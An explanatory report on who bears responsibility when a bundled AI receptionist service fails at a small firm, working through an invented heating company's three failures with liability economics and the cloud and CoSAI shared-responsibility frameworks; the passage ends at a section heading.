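# Who is responsible when a managed AI service goes wrong at a small firm

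## The bundled AI service and the parties to it

A bundled AI service is a single managed product that combines an AI model with hosting, set-up and maintenance. The company that sells and runs it is the supplier. For a regular fee, the supplier chooses the model, hosts it, connects it to the buyer's phone line or calendar, and updates it as it sees fit. The buyer, or client, is a small firm with no technical staff, such as a plumber or an estate agent. The model developer, often a company the client has never dealt with, trained the underlying model. The affected person is the customer, job applicant or other outsider harmed by a bad output.

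In practice, several companies share the work of providing a bundled AI service, and the client does some of it too, perhaps without noticing. But a client that buys the whole package from one company may well assume that this company is responsible for all of it.

### Who does what in products on sale in 2026

Telephone assistants are the clearest example. In October 2026 BT, the British telecoms company, launched one for small firms, including trades, estate agents and pubs. It answers calls at any hour, books appointments through Outlook or Google Calendar and, according to BT, needs "minimal technical expertise". The client mostly supplies information. BT's *AI Receptionist* describes an assistant that learns from the firm's website, its list of common questions and any documents the firm uploads. A client that wants help can pay £150 for an hour's guidance, which BT provides through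 a partner company, ITEL.

The service may involve companies other than BT. BT also sells an AI receptionist with Cloud Work, its internet phone system, and BT's *Power Productivity with AI Receptionist*, a leaflet from April 2026, pitches that version at firms with no technical team. Under BT's contract terms, Cloud Work customers also enter a binding agreement with RingCentral, an American communications company. RingCentral runs its AI receptionist on OpenAI's models, according to TechIntelPro's *RingCentral Integrates OpenAI for Advanced Enterprise Voice AI* (2026). So a café owner who thinks of the receptionist as a BT product depends on three companies and has agreements with two of them, BT and RingCentral. RingCentral may also make the October product. BT's contract list includes a schedule for "AI Receptionist Everywhere", the name RingCentral (2025) gave to a standalone version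 of its assistant, but BT's product page does not name the maker, so a customer would have to ask.

Jobber, which sells software to home-service businesses, offers an AI assistant closer to what a heating firm would buy. It costs $29 a month for 30 conversations, and Jobber's help pages explain in unusual detail who controls what. The client writes the greeting, describes its services and policies, decides whether the assistant may book or move appointments by itself, and lists the words that should send a call to a human. The client can also read or listen to every conversation afterwards. Jobber runs the rest, and may refuse a greeting that misrepresents the business or could put a caller at risk.

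The client can control only the options the provider offers. In *Will AI Receptionist accept sophisticated prompts for more custom responses and actions*, Kim answered the title's question for Jobber's product team by pointing to the business profile, the intake form and the list of escalation words. These options did not include a choice of model. In *AI and Security*, another Jobber client told MollyT that Jobber's subcontractor list named OpenAI for the AI tools, and complained of being unable to have the AI turned off.

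Some suppliers take on more. With Moneypenny's *AI Receptionist*, a Moneypenny employee maps out how calls should go and fills in the assistant's knowledge base with the client, and human receptionists can take over calls that need them. Moneypenny sums up the arrangement in its advertising: "You set the boundaries. We make sure they hold." That division of labour is clear enough, but it leaves open what happens when the client never thought to set a boundary.

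Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, reaches small firms by a different route. In early 2026 Microsoft was offering a version for businesses of up to 300 users at $21 per user a month, sold with the help of outside IT firms. An IT firm that sets up and manages Copilot for a client is the supplier, even though Microsoft hosts the AI. Petri's *AI Shared Responsibility Is Now an MSP Problem*, written for those IT firms, divides the work three ways. Microsoft secures the platform, the IT firm secures the client's accounts and permissions, and the client's staff decide what to type and what to do with the answer. According to the article, clients tend to assume the IT firm handles all of it.

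### An invented firm and three failures

The following example is invented. A heating-repair firm with twelve staff pays a supplier £500 a month for an assistant that answers callers and books visits. Another company developed the model. Some months in, the supplier sends out an update, after which the assistant also ranks the people who apply to the firm for jobs, and the firm starts to use the rankings. (None of the telephone products above advertises that feature. Copilot Business does let a client build "agents" that automate business processes, so an IT firm could plausibly put together something similar.)

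In failure A, a caller reports a smell of gas one evening. The assistant advises waiting until morning, when an engineer can come. The caller waits, and the leak causes an injury.

In failure B, the assistant promises a caller a discount that the firm does not offer.

In failure C, the assistant gives older applicants lower scores than younger ones with similar records.

Failure A may be less far-fetched than it looks for a product that mostly books boiler services. *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses* (Corbeels, 2026) recounts that a stroke patient in Britain reported trying five times to get past her medical practice's AI receptionist to book an appointment, and that the practice later withdrew the tool. The assistant failed to understand her rather than giving dangerous advice, but for someone in urgent need the two can be about equally harmful.

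### Where each failure could start

An assistant like the heating firm's has six layers, and control over them looks roughly like this:

| Layer | What it includes | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained system that produces the answers | The model developer trains it; the supplier chooses it and decides when to switch |
| Hosting | The computers and connections that keep it running | The supplier, often on machines it rents from a cloud company |
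| Instructions and settings | Standing text on how the assistant should behave, plus options such as "urgent" words | The supplier writes the standing text and decides which options exist; the client fills them in |
| The client's own documents | Website, price list, common questions, job adverts | The client writes them; the supplier decides how the system uses them |
| Connected tools | Calendar, call transfer, booking form, mailbox | The supplier builds the connection; the client or another company runs what is at the other end |
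| Everyday use | Answering transferred calls, reading transcripts, acting on rankings | The client |

Failure A could start with any of them. The model may treat a gas leak as an ordinary heating fault. The supplier may have left gas out of its standing instructions, or the client may have left it out of the settings it filled in. Clients of Jobber's *Receptionist* choose which words mark a call as urgent, and Jobber's examples include a burst pipe and no heat. A heating firm that copied only those examples would have nothing about gas on its list, and a caller who mentioned "a funny smell by the boiler" might never reach a person.

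The error may also come from the firm's website. Suppose the firm states there that it deals with evening enquiries the next working day. That policy is sensible for a cold radiator, but an assistant that draws on the site may apply it to a gas leak. BT promises that the Cloud Work receptionist will refresh its knowledge whenever the client's website changes. This is convenient, but it also means that anyone who edits the website may change how the assistant responds.

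Even a well-instructed assistant can fail when it hands a call to a person. Jobber warns clients that the number for transferred calls must differ from the business's own number, or the transfer may not work properly. The on-call engineer may be asleep. The month's allowance may also have run out, and a cold week in January could use up a small one quickly. BT switches its assistant off once the minutes are used up, unless the client has bought more or enabled extra charges, which are off by default. A Jobber client can choose to have the assistant pause after 30 conversations and only take messages.

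Hosting faults are more likely to stop the service responding than to make it give bad advice. They can also involve another company, because the phone line and the assistant may come from different suppliers. NHS North East London (2026), a health service body, warned medical practices that support for virtual receptionists would be split between the two suppliers, and advised them to agree the arrangements before anything went wrong.

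Often no single layer will be to blame. The website says "next working day", the list of urgent words omits gas, the assistant's standing instructions are to offer the next free slot, and the model combines these into an answer that nobody wrote. Each party could truthfully claim that its own part worked as intended. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from a project that Microsoft funds, describes this as a general feature of AI supply chains, where some risks come from the interaction of parts built by different companies and show up only in use. It adds that knowledge is as scattered as control. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and the firm that uses it has the opposite problem. In failure A, the heating firm knows what a smell of gas means but has probably never seen the supplier's standing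 instructions.

Failure B probably has a more ordinary cause. Markate's *AI Instructions and Settings tips*, a help page from another supplier of AI receptionists, shows clients how to type a promotion into the assistant's instructions, using a 30% discount for first-time customers as the example. If the heating firm did that in spring and forgot to delete it, the assistant would still offer the discount in autumn. An old web page would have the same effect, and both mistakes would be the client's. But the model might also invent a discount, or agree to one because a caller pressed for it, in which case the client's only failure is not checking the transcripts. These cases sound the same to the caller, and only someone who can see both the call record and the settings from that day can tell them apart.

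The supplier looks more responsible for Failure C, since its update introduced the ranking. The model may have learned a bias from its training text, or the supplier's scoring instructions may favour recent qualifications, which younger applicants are more likely to have. But the client could also have contributed by providing a job advert that asked for someone "young and energetic", or by connecting a mailbox full of CVs that include dates of birth. In everyday use, a manager who interviews only the top five applicants is rejecting the rest because of their scores.

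Failure C is also much harder to notice than the other two. The transcript of the gas call would alarm anyone who read it, but a single low score for a 58-year-old heating engineer looks like an opinion about one applicant. The pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants, and a firm of twelve people may not hire enough in several years to see it. The supplier has hundreds of clients and might have enough data to find it if it checked.

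### Four questions inside the word "responsible"

Knowing who controls each layer does not settle who is responsible, partly because the word covers several questions at once. At least four are worth keeping apart:

- **Who must prevent the harm?** Someone has to write the rule about gas, test it and keep it working.
- **Who answers to a regulator?** An authority may question a firm, order changes or impose a fine, sometimes before anyone has come to harm.
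- **Who pays the affected person?** The injured caller wants compensation from somebody, and may not care which company it is.
- **Who bears the cost in the end?** Whoever pays the caller may recover the money from another party, or from an insurer.

Statements about responsibility that seem to conflict often answer different questions. Microsoft's guidance on sharing responsibility for AI generally assigns security duties to whoever performs the task. That guidance is about prevention and does not establish whom the injured caller can sue. NHS North East London was also concerned with prevention when it told each medical practice to carry out its own clinical safety assurance, although the practice neither built nor runs the assistant. Prevention can therefore involve both a duty to do the work properly and a duty to check that it was done properly.

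Reed and colleagues argue that AI which acts without human approval weakens the traditional link between controlling an activity and being able to answer for it. They would keep the regulated firm as the main responsible party but extend regulation to companies further up the supply chain, according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. The EU's AI Act already gives separate duties to the "provider" of a system, roughly the company that puts it on the market, and the "deployer", roughly the company that uses it.

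In failure A the four answers could easily be different parties. Suppose the missing rule belonged in the supplier's standing instructions, so that the supplier was best placed to prevent the injury. A safety regulator might still go to the heating firm first, because the caller rang that business. The caller might sue the heating firm for the same reason and win, say, £80,000. The firm would then try to recover the money from the supplier, which lawyers call recourse, but the contract might contain a liability cap, which limits what the supplier can owe. If the cap were a year's fees, the supplier would pay £6,000. The heating firm, or its insurer if the policy covered the loss, would pay the other £74,000.

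Failure B might never get that far, because the discount is probably small enough that the firm honours it and corrects the settings. In failure C, a rejected applicant may never learn that a machine ranked the applicants, let alone that it marked down older people. In that case nobody asks for compensation, and unless a regulator investigates, there is no cost for anyone to pass on.

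## Economic and ethical arguments about who should be responsible

In failure A the heating firm paid £74,000 of an £80,000 bill, although only the supplier could have added the missing rule about gas to the instructions. Whether that is a bad outcome depends on what liability is for. Economists mostly treat liability as an incentive to prevent accidents. Philosophers and lawyers also ask who deserves the blame, and they sometimes hold a different party responsible than economists would.

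### The least-cost avoider

The economic argument goes back to legal scholar Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book on tort theory (the theory of compensation for wrongs) in half a century and credits it with much of the field's vocabulary, including "cheapest cost avoider". Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that society should want the lowest total of accident losses and money spent avoiding them. They would therefore place the loss on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply, because that party will then pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the accident. If nobody knows who that is, they would place the loss on the party that can most easily bargain with the others to get the prevention done.

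Invented figures for the heating firm illustrate this. Suppose each of the supplier's clients has a 1% chance a year of an accident that does £200,000 of harm, an expected annual loss of £2,000. The supplier can remove 80% of the risk by testing the assistant on emergency calls, which costs only £50 per client because the work is spread over hundreds of them. The client can remove 50% by paying somebody £3,000 a year to check the assistant.

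| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Supplier only | £50 | £400 | £450 |
| Client only | £3,000 | £1,000 | £4,000 |
| Both | £3,050 | £200 | £3,250 |

(The last row assumes that the client's checks catch half of whatever the testing misses.)

The supplier is the least-cost avoider here. Its testing costs £50 and saves £1,600. The client's checks cost £3,000 and save £1,000 at most, so a sensible owner would not pay for them even if the law put the whole loss on the client.

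But this answer depends on the example's assumption that the client's checks are expensive, and some checks cost almost nothing. The owner could ring the firm's own number, mention a strange smell by the boiler and listen to the reply. If that took £20 worth of time a year and caught half of what the supplier's testing missed, it would save £200, so both parties ought to take care. A rule that makes one party fully liable would then give the other no reason to do so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this point to AI supply chains, arguing that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party not exposed to the losses will probably underinvest in reducing it.

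Even a crude rule that split every loss equally between supplier and client would work better. The supplier would still save £800 by spending £50 on testing, and the client would still save £100 by spending £20 on the phone call.

### What a liability cap does to the example

Suppose the £6,000 cap is restored, and the injured caller again sues the heating firm, which recovers what it can from the supplier. The supplier's expected bill per client falls from £2,000 to £60. Testing cuts that bill by 80%, which saves the supplier £48, but the testing costs £50. A supplier that considers only its liability therefore stops testing, and the total cost per client rises from £450 to £2,000.

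A small change in these figures would change the supplier's decision. Testing would break even at a cap of £6,250, and a supplier that expected to lose even one other client over the injury would probably keep testing. If testing cost more, the expected loss from damage to the supplier's reputation would have to be much larger. At £500 per client, testing would still be well worth it for society, but the supplier would have to stand to lose £62,500 per accident to break even.

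The heating firm stands to lose £194,000 whenever the harm occurs, but it knows too little to solve the problem by covering the supplier's £2 shortfall. It does not know that the supplier has stopped testing, and it could not easily tell whether the supplier had kept a promise to start again. Calabresi and Melamed accept that parties would reach an efficient result, whoever started out liable, if they could bargain at no cost and with perfect knowledge. The rule for uncertain cases therefore also seems to favour putting the loss on the supplier, since it already deals with the model developer and can change its practice for every client at once.

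### When a party cannot pay

Lawyers call a liable party judgment-proof when it is too poor to pay for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have.

Let *x* be what a party spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that care, and *h* the harm. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*, but a party whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* will minimise *x + p(x)y* instead. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) proves that the lower the party's assets, the less care it takes. The party may also take up activities that are not worth their risk. A liability cap affects these incentives in the same way as low assets,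 so a supplier with millions in the bank and a £6,000 cap has the same reason to test as a supplier that owns £6,000.

Shavell also found that the problem is milder under negligence, where a party pays only if it failed to take proper care, than under strict liability, where it pays regardless. Under strict liability, the capped supplier would spend £50 on testing to cut its expected bill by £48, from £60 to £12, so it has no financial reason to test. Under negligence, a supplier that tests properly owes nothing, so the same £50 saves it the full £60, and it tests. This works only if a court can find out whether the supplier tested properly. *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* identifies another weakness of negligence, which is that a careful party does not pay for the accidents that still happen and so may do too much of the risky activity. A supplier that tests diligently might go on selling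 automated answering to firms whose emergency calls need a person.

Finally, suppose the heating firm has only £60,000 in assets and no insurance for this kind of harm. If the caller wins £200,000, the firm pays everything it has, plus the £6,000 it recovers from the supplier, and the caller is left £134,000 short.

The owner had little reason to insure against this. A fair premium for £200,000 of cover would be £2,000 a year, and 70% of that would cover losses the firm could never have paid itself. That is why Shavell considers making insurance compulsory. Compulsory insurance works well when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. In the example, an insurer that could verify that the supplier tests its service would charge £400 instead of £2,000, so the heating firm would have a strong reason to look for a supplier that does. An insurer that cannot verify testing charges everyone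 the same, and compulsory cover may then make people less careful.

Another of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to someone else who has money and can control the injurer's conduct. The supplier seems to fit that description, but suppliers can be judgment-proof too. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) warns that AI legal services often come from young companies with limited funds, and that their customers, who turned to AI because they could not afford a lawyer, are badly placed to sue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem from studies of environmental liability, but how much it matters for AI is still unclear.

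### The case for leaving responsibility with the client

The arguments so far favour holding the supplier responsible. There are also good reasons to hold the heating firm responsible, but each applies only to some failures.

One argument for holding the firm responsible is that it chose how to use the AI service. It freely chose to put the service on a phone line that people ring about gas, and only the firm can decide to take it off. If the firm pays when things go wrong, it has a reason to ask whether evening calls should go to an engineer instead. This argument seems right for failure A. It is weaker for failure C, because the ranking of applicants arrived in an update that the firm didn't ask for, though the firm did choose to start using the rankings.

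The firm also knows its customers, including how vaguely they describe a smell of gas, but this knowledge helps only if the firm can use it to adjust the service. A firm that can add "smell" to a list of urgent words should probably be responsible for leaving it out. If the supplier offers no such list, the firm can only complain or cancel.

Another argument is that whoever benefits from the assistant should bear the risk. The firm saves a receptionist's wages, and the supplier collects £6,000 a year from this client and similar sums from many others. This is a reason for making both of them pay something, but it does not help much in choosing between them.

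The strongest reason for holding the firm responsible is that the victim can find it. The caller rang a heating company and may never learn that a supplier exists. Many good claims would fail if the caller had to work out which of several companies wrote the faulty instruction. But this argument only supports letting the caller claim from the firm first. It doesn't settle who should bear the cost in the end, and a claim against the firm does the caller little good if the firm has only £60,000.

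*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that if operators could escape responsibility because the AI acted on its own, they would gain by controlling their systems less. That is a good reason to reject "the assistant did it" as a defence, and it applies at least as strongly to the supplier, which has far more control to give up.

### The moral crumple zone and the problem of many hands

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The operator protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar pattern, in which the supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability but the designer of the component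 that caused the error is not.

In failure C, this could be the manager who interviewed the five highest-scoring applicants. The whole heating firm could end up in the same position. It is the last party in the chain before the victim, its name is on the van, and it sees less of the system than any other party except the caller.

People who approve an AI service's output are sometimes at fault. A manager who had every CV but read only the scores did something wrong, even if the scores came from elsewhere. Fault depends on whether the person had the information, time and authority to overrule the system. If they did, calling them a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little control over, understates their responsibility.

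In the problem of many hands, by contrast, nobody may be blamed. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to find any one person whose contribution deserves blame. The gas advice that combined a web page, a word list and a standing instruction is a small example.

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh discuss this problem in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). One of their ideas is the "accountability horizon", which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains as each company's limited view of the chain beyond the companies it has contracts with. The heating firm can perhaps see its supplier, but not the developer behind it. According to *Governing AI Agents*, Cobbe and colleagues also suggest that companies may create the many-hands problem deliberately. A supplier that splits its service among several subcontractors may save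 money and also becomes harder to sue.

These observations are persuasive as descriptions, but they do not show that nobody can be held to account. Each company can at least see the one next to it, so in principle the caller could claim from the heating firm, the firm from the supplier and the supplier from the developer, without anyone seeing the whole chain. Liability caps break this sequence, and companies choose to write them. The horizon is also partly a choice, since a supplier could agree to show clients its standing instructions and tell them when it changes model.

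### Proposals that tie liability to control

Several recent proposals would divide responsibility according to who controlled the part that failed. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) separates five layers: the goal a system is trained to pursue, its training, its deployment, the user's prompt, and oversight once it is running. People make deliberate choices at every layer, so a court could trace those choices and grade each party's share by how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also places liability for a failed layer on whoever controls it, and adds that naming an owner further down the chain does not shift that liability. This is close to Reed and colleagues' suggestion that regulators look to each party's contribution, knowledge and control.

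The approach gives sensible answers in the heating firm's easy cases. The client pays for failure B if it left an expired discount in the settings, and the supplier pays for failure C if its scoring instructions favoured recent qualifications. Colorado already has a similar rule for some discrimination cases. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a 2026 state law divides responsibility between developers and deployers by their relative fault when an automated system materially influenced an important decision.

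Responsibility is harder to assign in a bundled service. Hilbert's deployment layer includes the system's instructions and safeguards, and the supplier and the client each write some of those. Tracing a failure to that layer therefore does not show which of them is responsible. Hilbert accepts that how to divide responsibility among many parties is unresolved, and looks to American environmental law, which can divide the cost of cleaning up a polluted site among those who contributed to the pollution.

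Someone also has to work out which layer failed. Hopkins (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argues that AI supply chains lack the modular structure that lets other industries isolate a faulty part. A mechanic can remove a brake and test it, but the gas advice in failure A may not have come from any single faulty part.

Writers also disagree about foreseeability. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that neither developer nor user can predict the specific failure. Knowing in general that AI makes mistakes may show that each owes some duty of care, but it does not show how to divide the fault between them. The paper's proposed solution relies on the log of what the user and the system did. Blycha and colleagues are stricter. They argue that the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, so a deployer cannot use an agent's unpredictability as a defence when that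 unpredictability is the known risk. The stricter view seems right for failure A, because anyone who sells or buys a telephone assistant for a heating business can foresee calls about gas. But it still leaves both the supplier and the client liable, somebody has to work out the proportions, and the log normally belongs to the supplier.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) advises regulators to focus less on the AI and more on the "risk chain", meaning everything that leads to harm in a particular use. A regulator that followed this advice might require every heating firm's phone line to give out the gas emergency number, whether a person or an AI answers. That would prevent most versions of failure A without settling whose layer it was in, but it would not address failure C.

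### Formal models of AI supply chains

Two formal models describe how safety incentives pass along a supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one company that provides an AI model to several competing firms. The company first chooses how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit of output is *a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β*, where *n* is the amount of safety data the company collects and *k* is the amount the firm collects. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because the company's data fits the firm's task less well than the firm's own data does, and *b* measures how much too little safety training raises the firm's cost.

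In this model the upstream company may invest too little in safety, because its fees capture only part of the benefit. It invests more when firms pay a flat subscription than when they pay by use, which is mildly encouraging for bundled services. More surprisingly, if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the upstream company, fees rise but safety investment does not change.

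That seems to contradict the worked example, where it mattered a great deal who bore the loss, but the two cases differ in what people know and what they can pay. Tsoy's firms see how much the upstream company has invested before they agree a fee, so the fee rewards investment in safety, and nobody in the model goes bankrupt. The heating firm cannot see that investment and may own only £60,000. The model also assumes identical firms, perfectly enforced regulation and errors that more training data will reduce. More training data would not obviously fix a missing instruction about gas, and a heating firm that cannot train a model has no real equivalent of *k*.

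Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study minimum safety standards instead of damages. They find that a weak standard for the downstream firm alone can make the product less safe. Suppose, using invented numbers and the simplest version of their model, that an upstream and a downstream company each earn £1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and each spends 10p times the square of the units it adds. Without regulation, each adds five units, for a total of ten, and makes a profit of £7.50. If the regulator requires the downstream company to deliver at least nine units, the upstream company can add nothing and still earn £9, because the downstream company must then supply all nine. The downstream company spends £8.10 and keeps 90p, and the product has nine units of safety instead of ten.

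Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies can avoid the backfiring effect and even leave both better off. Tsoy's model does not produce the effect, which Tsoy attributes partly to the earlier paper's simpler costs and lack of competition between downstream firms. The mechanism is plausible, but it would be rash to assume that it always applies. In both models, the downstream company can improve the AI. If a duty fell only on a client that can't, the client would have to choose between breaking the rule and giving up the service.

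### What the arguments need to know

The answer depends on figures that the theory can't provide, and small changes in those figures can reverse it. Testing would no longer be worth doing if it cost more than £1,600 per client. If a client could find most faults with a few phone calls, the client would be the least-cost avoider for those faults.

Detection matters as much as cost. Suppose a harm is as large and as likely as the one in the example but, as with failure C, most victims never find out. If only one in forty brings a claim, testing saves even a supplier with uncapped liability just £40, so the supplier stops testing. No division of liability between supplier and client will then help much, because so few victims claim.

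Both parties' solvency matters, and it affects prevention and compensation differently. A supplier with no cap on its liability and only £20,000 in assets would still test, because testing would save it £160 a year per client. But if the accident happened anyway, the supplier and the heating firm together could pay the caller only £80,000 of the £200,000.

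## Cloud shared-responsibility frameworks

If responsibility depends on control, someone has to write down who controls what. Cloud companies have published such lists for more than fifteen years, and security groups have recently extended them to AI. The lists are specific enough to test on the heating firm's three failures, although they were written mostly for larger customers and focus more on hackers than on bad advice.

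### Security "of" the cloud and "in" the cloud

When companies first moved to the cloud, they were unsure whether the cloud company or the customer was liable for a breach. According to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), both turned out to be liable, and the shared responsibility model came out of that confusion. The model is a published division of tasks between a cloud company and its customer, layer by layer.

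The *Shared Responsibility Model* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is the classic framework. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides each machine among customers. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, including its own data and applications.

How responsibility is divided between the provider and the customer depends on what the customer rents. A customer that rents a bare virtual machine has to update the operating system and configure the firewall. If it uses a managed database instead, AWS runs the operating system, and the customer mainly looks after its data and decides who may see them. The provider takes on still more when the customer rents finished software, but Microsoft says the customer always remains responsible for its data, devices, accounts and control over access.

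In AWS's examples, a "shared" control is a pair of separate jobs with the same name. AWS patches its machines and trains its staff, while the customer patches its own programs and trains its own staff. Responsibility for the gas advice in failure A is harder to divide, because the supplier's instructions, the client's web page and the model all contributed to a single sentence.

AWS divides responsibility for AI in much the same way. *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which covers AWS's service for running AI agents, uses the same "of" and "in" wording. Under *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS handles incidents in Bedrock, its service for offering AI models, and customers handle incidents on their own side. But if the heating firm's assistant ran on Bedrock, AWS's customer would be the supplier. The heating firm would be the supplier's customer, and the division between AWS and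 its own customers doesn't assign it a role.

### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft divides an AI product into platform, application and usage layers. The platform consists of the model and the machines and filters around it. The application is the part people use, including plugins and safety systems. A Microsoft slide deck puts user training, access and data governance in the usage layer.

Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished software such as Copilot, because it requires the least responsibility and expertise from them. This is sound advice for a firm with no technical staff, and a firm that buys a bundled service is following it.

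In Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, the company accepts operational responsibility for the whole application stack of its finished software. At the usage layer, customers must still train their users, set policies, work out which laws apply and make sure that somebody reviews the outputs. That suits an office worker who asks Copilot for a letter and reads it before sending it. On a telephone line, the caller hears the answer before anyone at the heating firm can check it, and the firm can't train callers because they are members of the public. If the firm reads the transcript the next morning, it may still be able to withdraw a discount, but it will be too late to deal with a gas leak.

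### The Coalition for Secure AI's five layers

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that publishes guidance on AI security. Its governing board approved CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) on 26 May 2026. CoSAI uses five layers and divides the tasks for a fully managed application roughly as follows:

| Layer | Customer's tasks | Supplier's tasks |
|---|---|---|
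| Business and usage | Strategy, policies, staff training | Usage reports, administrative controls |
| Information | Data governance, privacy policies, classifying data | Content filtering, encryption, control over where data are kept |
| Application | Configuration, business rules, workflow | Design, safety systems, plugins |
| Platform | Usage limits, and the choice of model if the supplier offers one | Running the model, guardrails |
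| Model | None | The model, its safety and its training data |

CoSAI's main principle is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity". CoSAI also distinguishes accountable parties from responsible ones. In the usual management sense, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for it.

CoSAI's summary matrix does not follow the principle very well. It has a customer row and a supplier row for each layer. For a managed application, the customer's row reads "Shared" in four layers and "N/A" in the fifth, while the supplier's row reads "Provider-managed" in all five. CoSAI's key defines "Provider-managed" as a layer that the supplier owns and operates, and "Shared" as one where both parties have obligations, so the matrix puts four of the layers in both categories.

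In the column for rented infrastructure, the customer's row reads "Customer-owned" throughout, which CoSAI defines as full accountability for the customer. But the supplier's row still reads "Provider-managed", so the cells don't identify a single accountable party.

A more generous reading is that the principle applies to activities and the matrix only describes layers. Security consultant Robert Chuvala reads it that way in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), treating "shared" as a sign that the reader has not yet divided the work finely enough. For example, keeping an application online and keeping the model behind it available are two activities with two owners. CoSAI's component tables support this reading, since every row names exactly one accountable party.

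Other parts of the document do not support the principle. CoSAI's list of the evidence required for each layer names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. CoSAI Wizards' *Layer Integration Matrix*, a companion website based on an earlier draft, uses "shared" in yet another sense, for a party that does or supports the work but is not accountable for it. The principle would hold under that definition, but the supplier would also be accountable for training the client's staff.

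The component tables have a more practical problem for a small firm, because they make the organisation that uses the AI "Responsible" for application design and safety systems and the developer accountable for them. If the tables are taken literally, the heating firm would do the design work and the supplier would answer for it. CoSAI's table for managed applications gives both jobs to the supplier, which is the only arrangement that makes sense for a client with no technical staff.

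### More autonomy, less accountability for the customer

CoSAI also assigns accountability according to how independently an AI agent acts. Its scale, adapted from self-driving cars, runs from L0, where the system only provides information, to L5, where it acts fully autonomously. At L0 and L1, the customer keeps primary accountability because a person starts every action. At L2 and L3, accountability for the agent's behaviour moves to the application developer. At L4 and L5, the developer has "shared accountability" with the company that provides the agent software, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of one accountable party. The customer remains accountable for setting the agent's limits and deciding when a human should step in.

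The heating firm's assistant answers calls and books visits with nobody watching, so it is probably at L4. The ranking of job applicants only gives a manager information, so it is at L0 or L1. Under CoSAI's scale, the companies behind the assistant are therefore largely accountable for how it handles the gas call, and the heating firm is largely accountable for the rankings.

The first result fits the argument from control. The second seems harsh, because a manager who can reject a score still has little control over a bias that individual scores do not reveal.

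### The three failures under CoSAI's framework

In a bundled service, the supplier is usually what CoSAI calls the application developer. On that assumption, its framework gives these answers:

| What went wrong | Who is accountable |
|---|---|
| A: the standing instructions leave out gas | Supplier |
| A: the client's list of urgent words leaves out gas | Client |
| A: the assistant applies "next working day" from the website to a leak | Supplier or client, depending on which table one uses |
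| B: the client left an expired discount in the settings | Client |
| B: the model invented the discount | Unclear |
| C: the scoring instructions favour recent qualifications | Supplier |
| C: the model learned a bias in training | Model developer, though CoSAI puts fairness outside its scope |
| C: the manager interviews only the top five | Client |

The clear answers are sensible ones. They also match what most people would say after looking at who wrote the faulty part.

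Responsibility for the website is harder to assign. CoSAI's separate table on the kinds of text that reach a model makes the developer of finished software responsible for the state of any documents the system retrieves, which would include the "next working day" page. But its main table leaves data governance with the customer, and the heating firm wrote the page. Although CoSAI doesn't make this split itself, a sensible compromise would be to hold the firm responsible for the page's accuracy and the supplier responsible for whether the assistant applies it to emergencies.

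The same table makes the customer responsible for user input. This works when the customer's own employees type the questions. On the heating firm's phone line, the firm would be responsible for how clearly a frightened caller describes a smell.

Responsibility for an invented discount is even harder to assign, because CoSAI excludes hallucinations from its work. Chuvala argues that a company can no longer write a policy making "the AI provider" responsible for accuracy. In his view, the customer is responsible for accepting the business risk and designing the application well. That may be fair to a company that builds its own product on a model. In a bundled service, however, the client accepts the risk and the supplier designs the application, so they again share responsibility for accuracy.

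All of this assumes that the supplier built the assistant. CoSAI describes eight kinds of party, and none of them is a company that resells or sets up somebody else's AI. When BT sells an AI receptionist that RingCentral runs, the application developer is presumably RingCentral, though the café owner will call BT first. CoSAI's list also leaves out the outside IT firms that Petri writes for.

### The AI Controls Matrix and the "agent owner"

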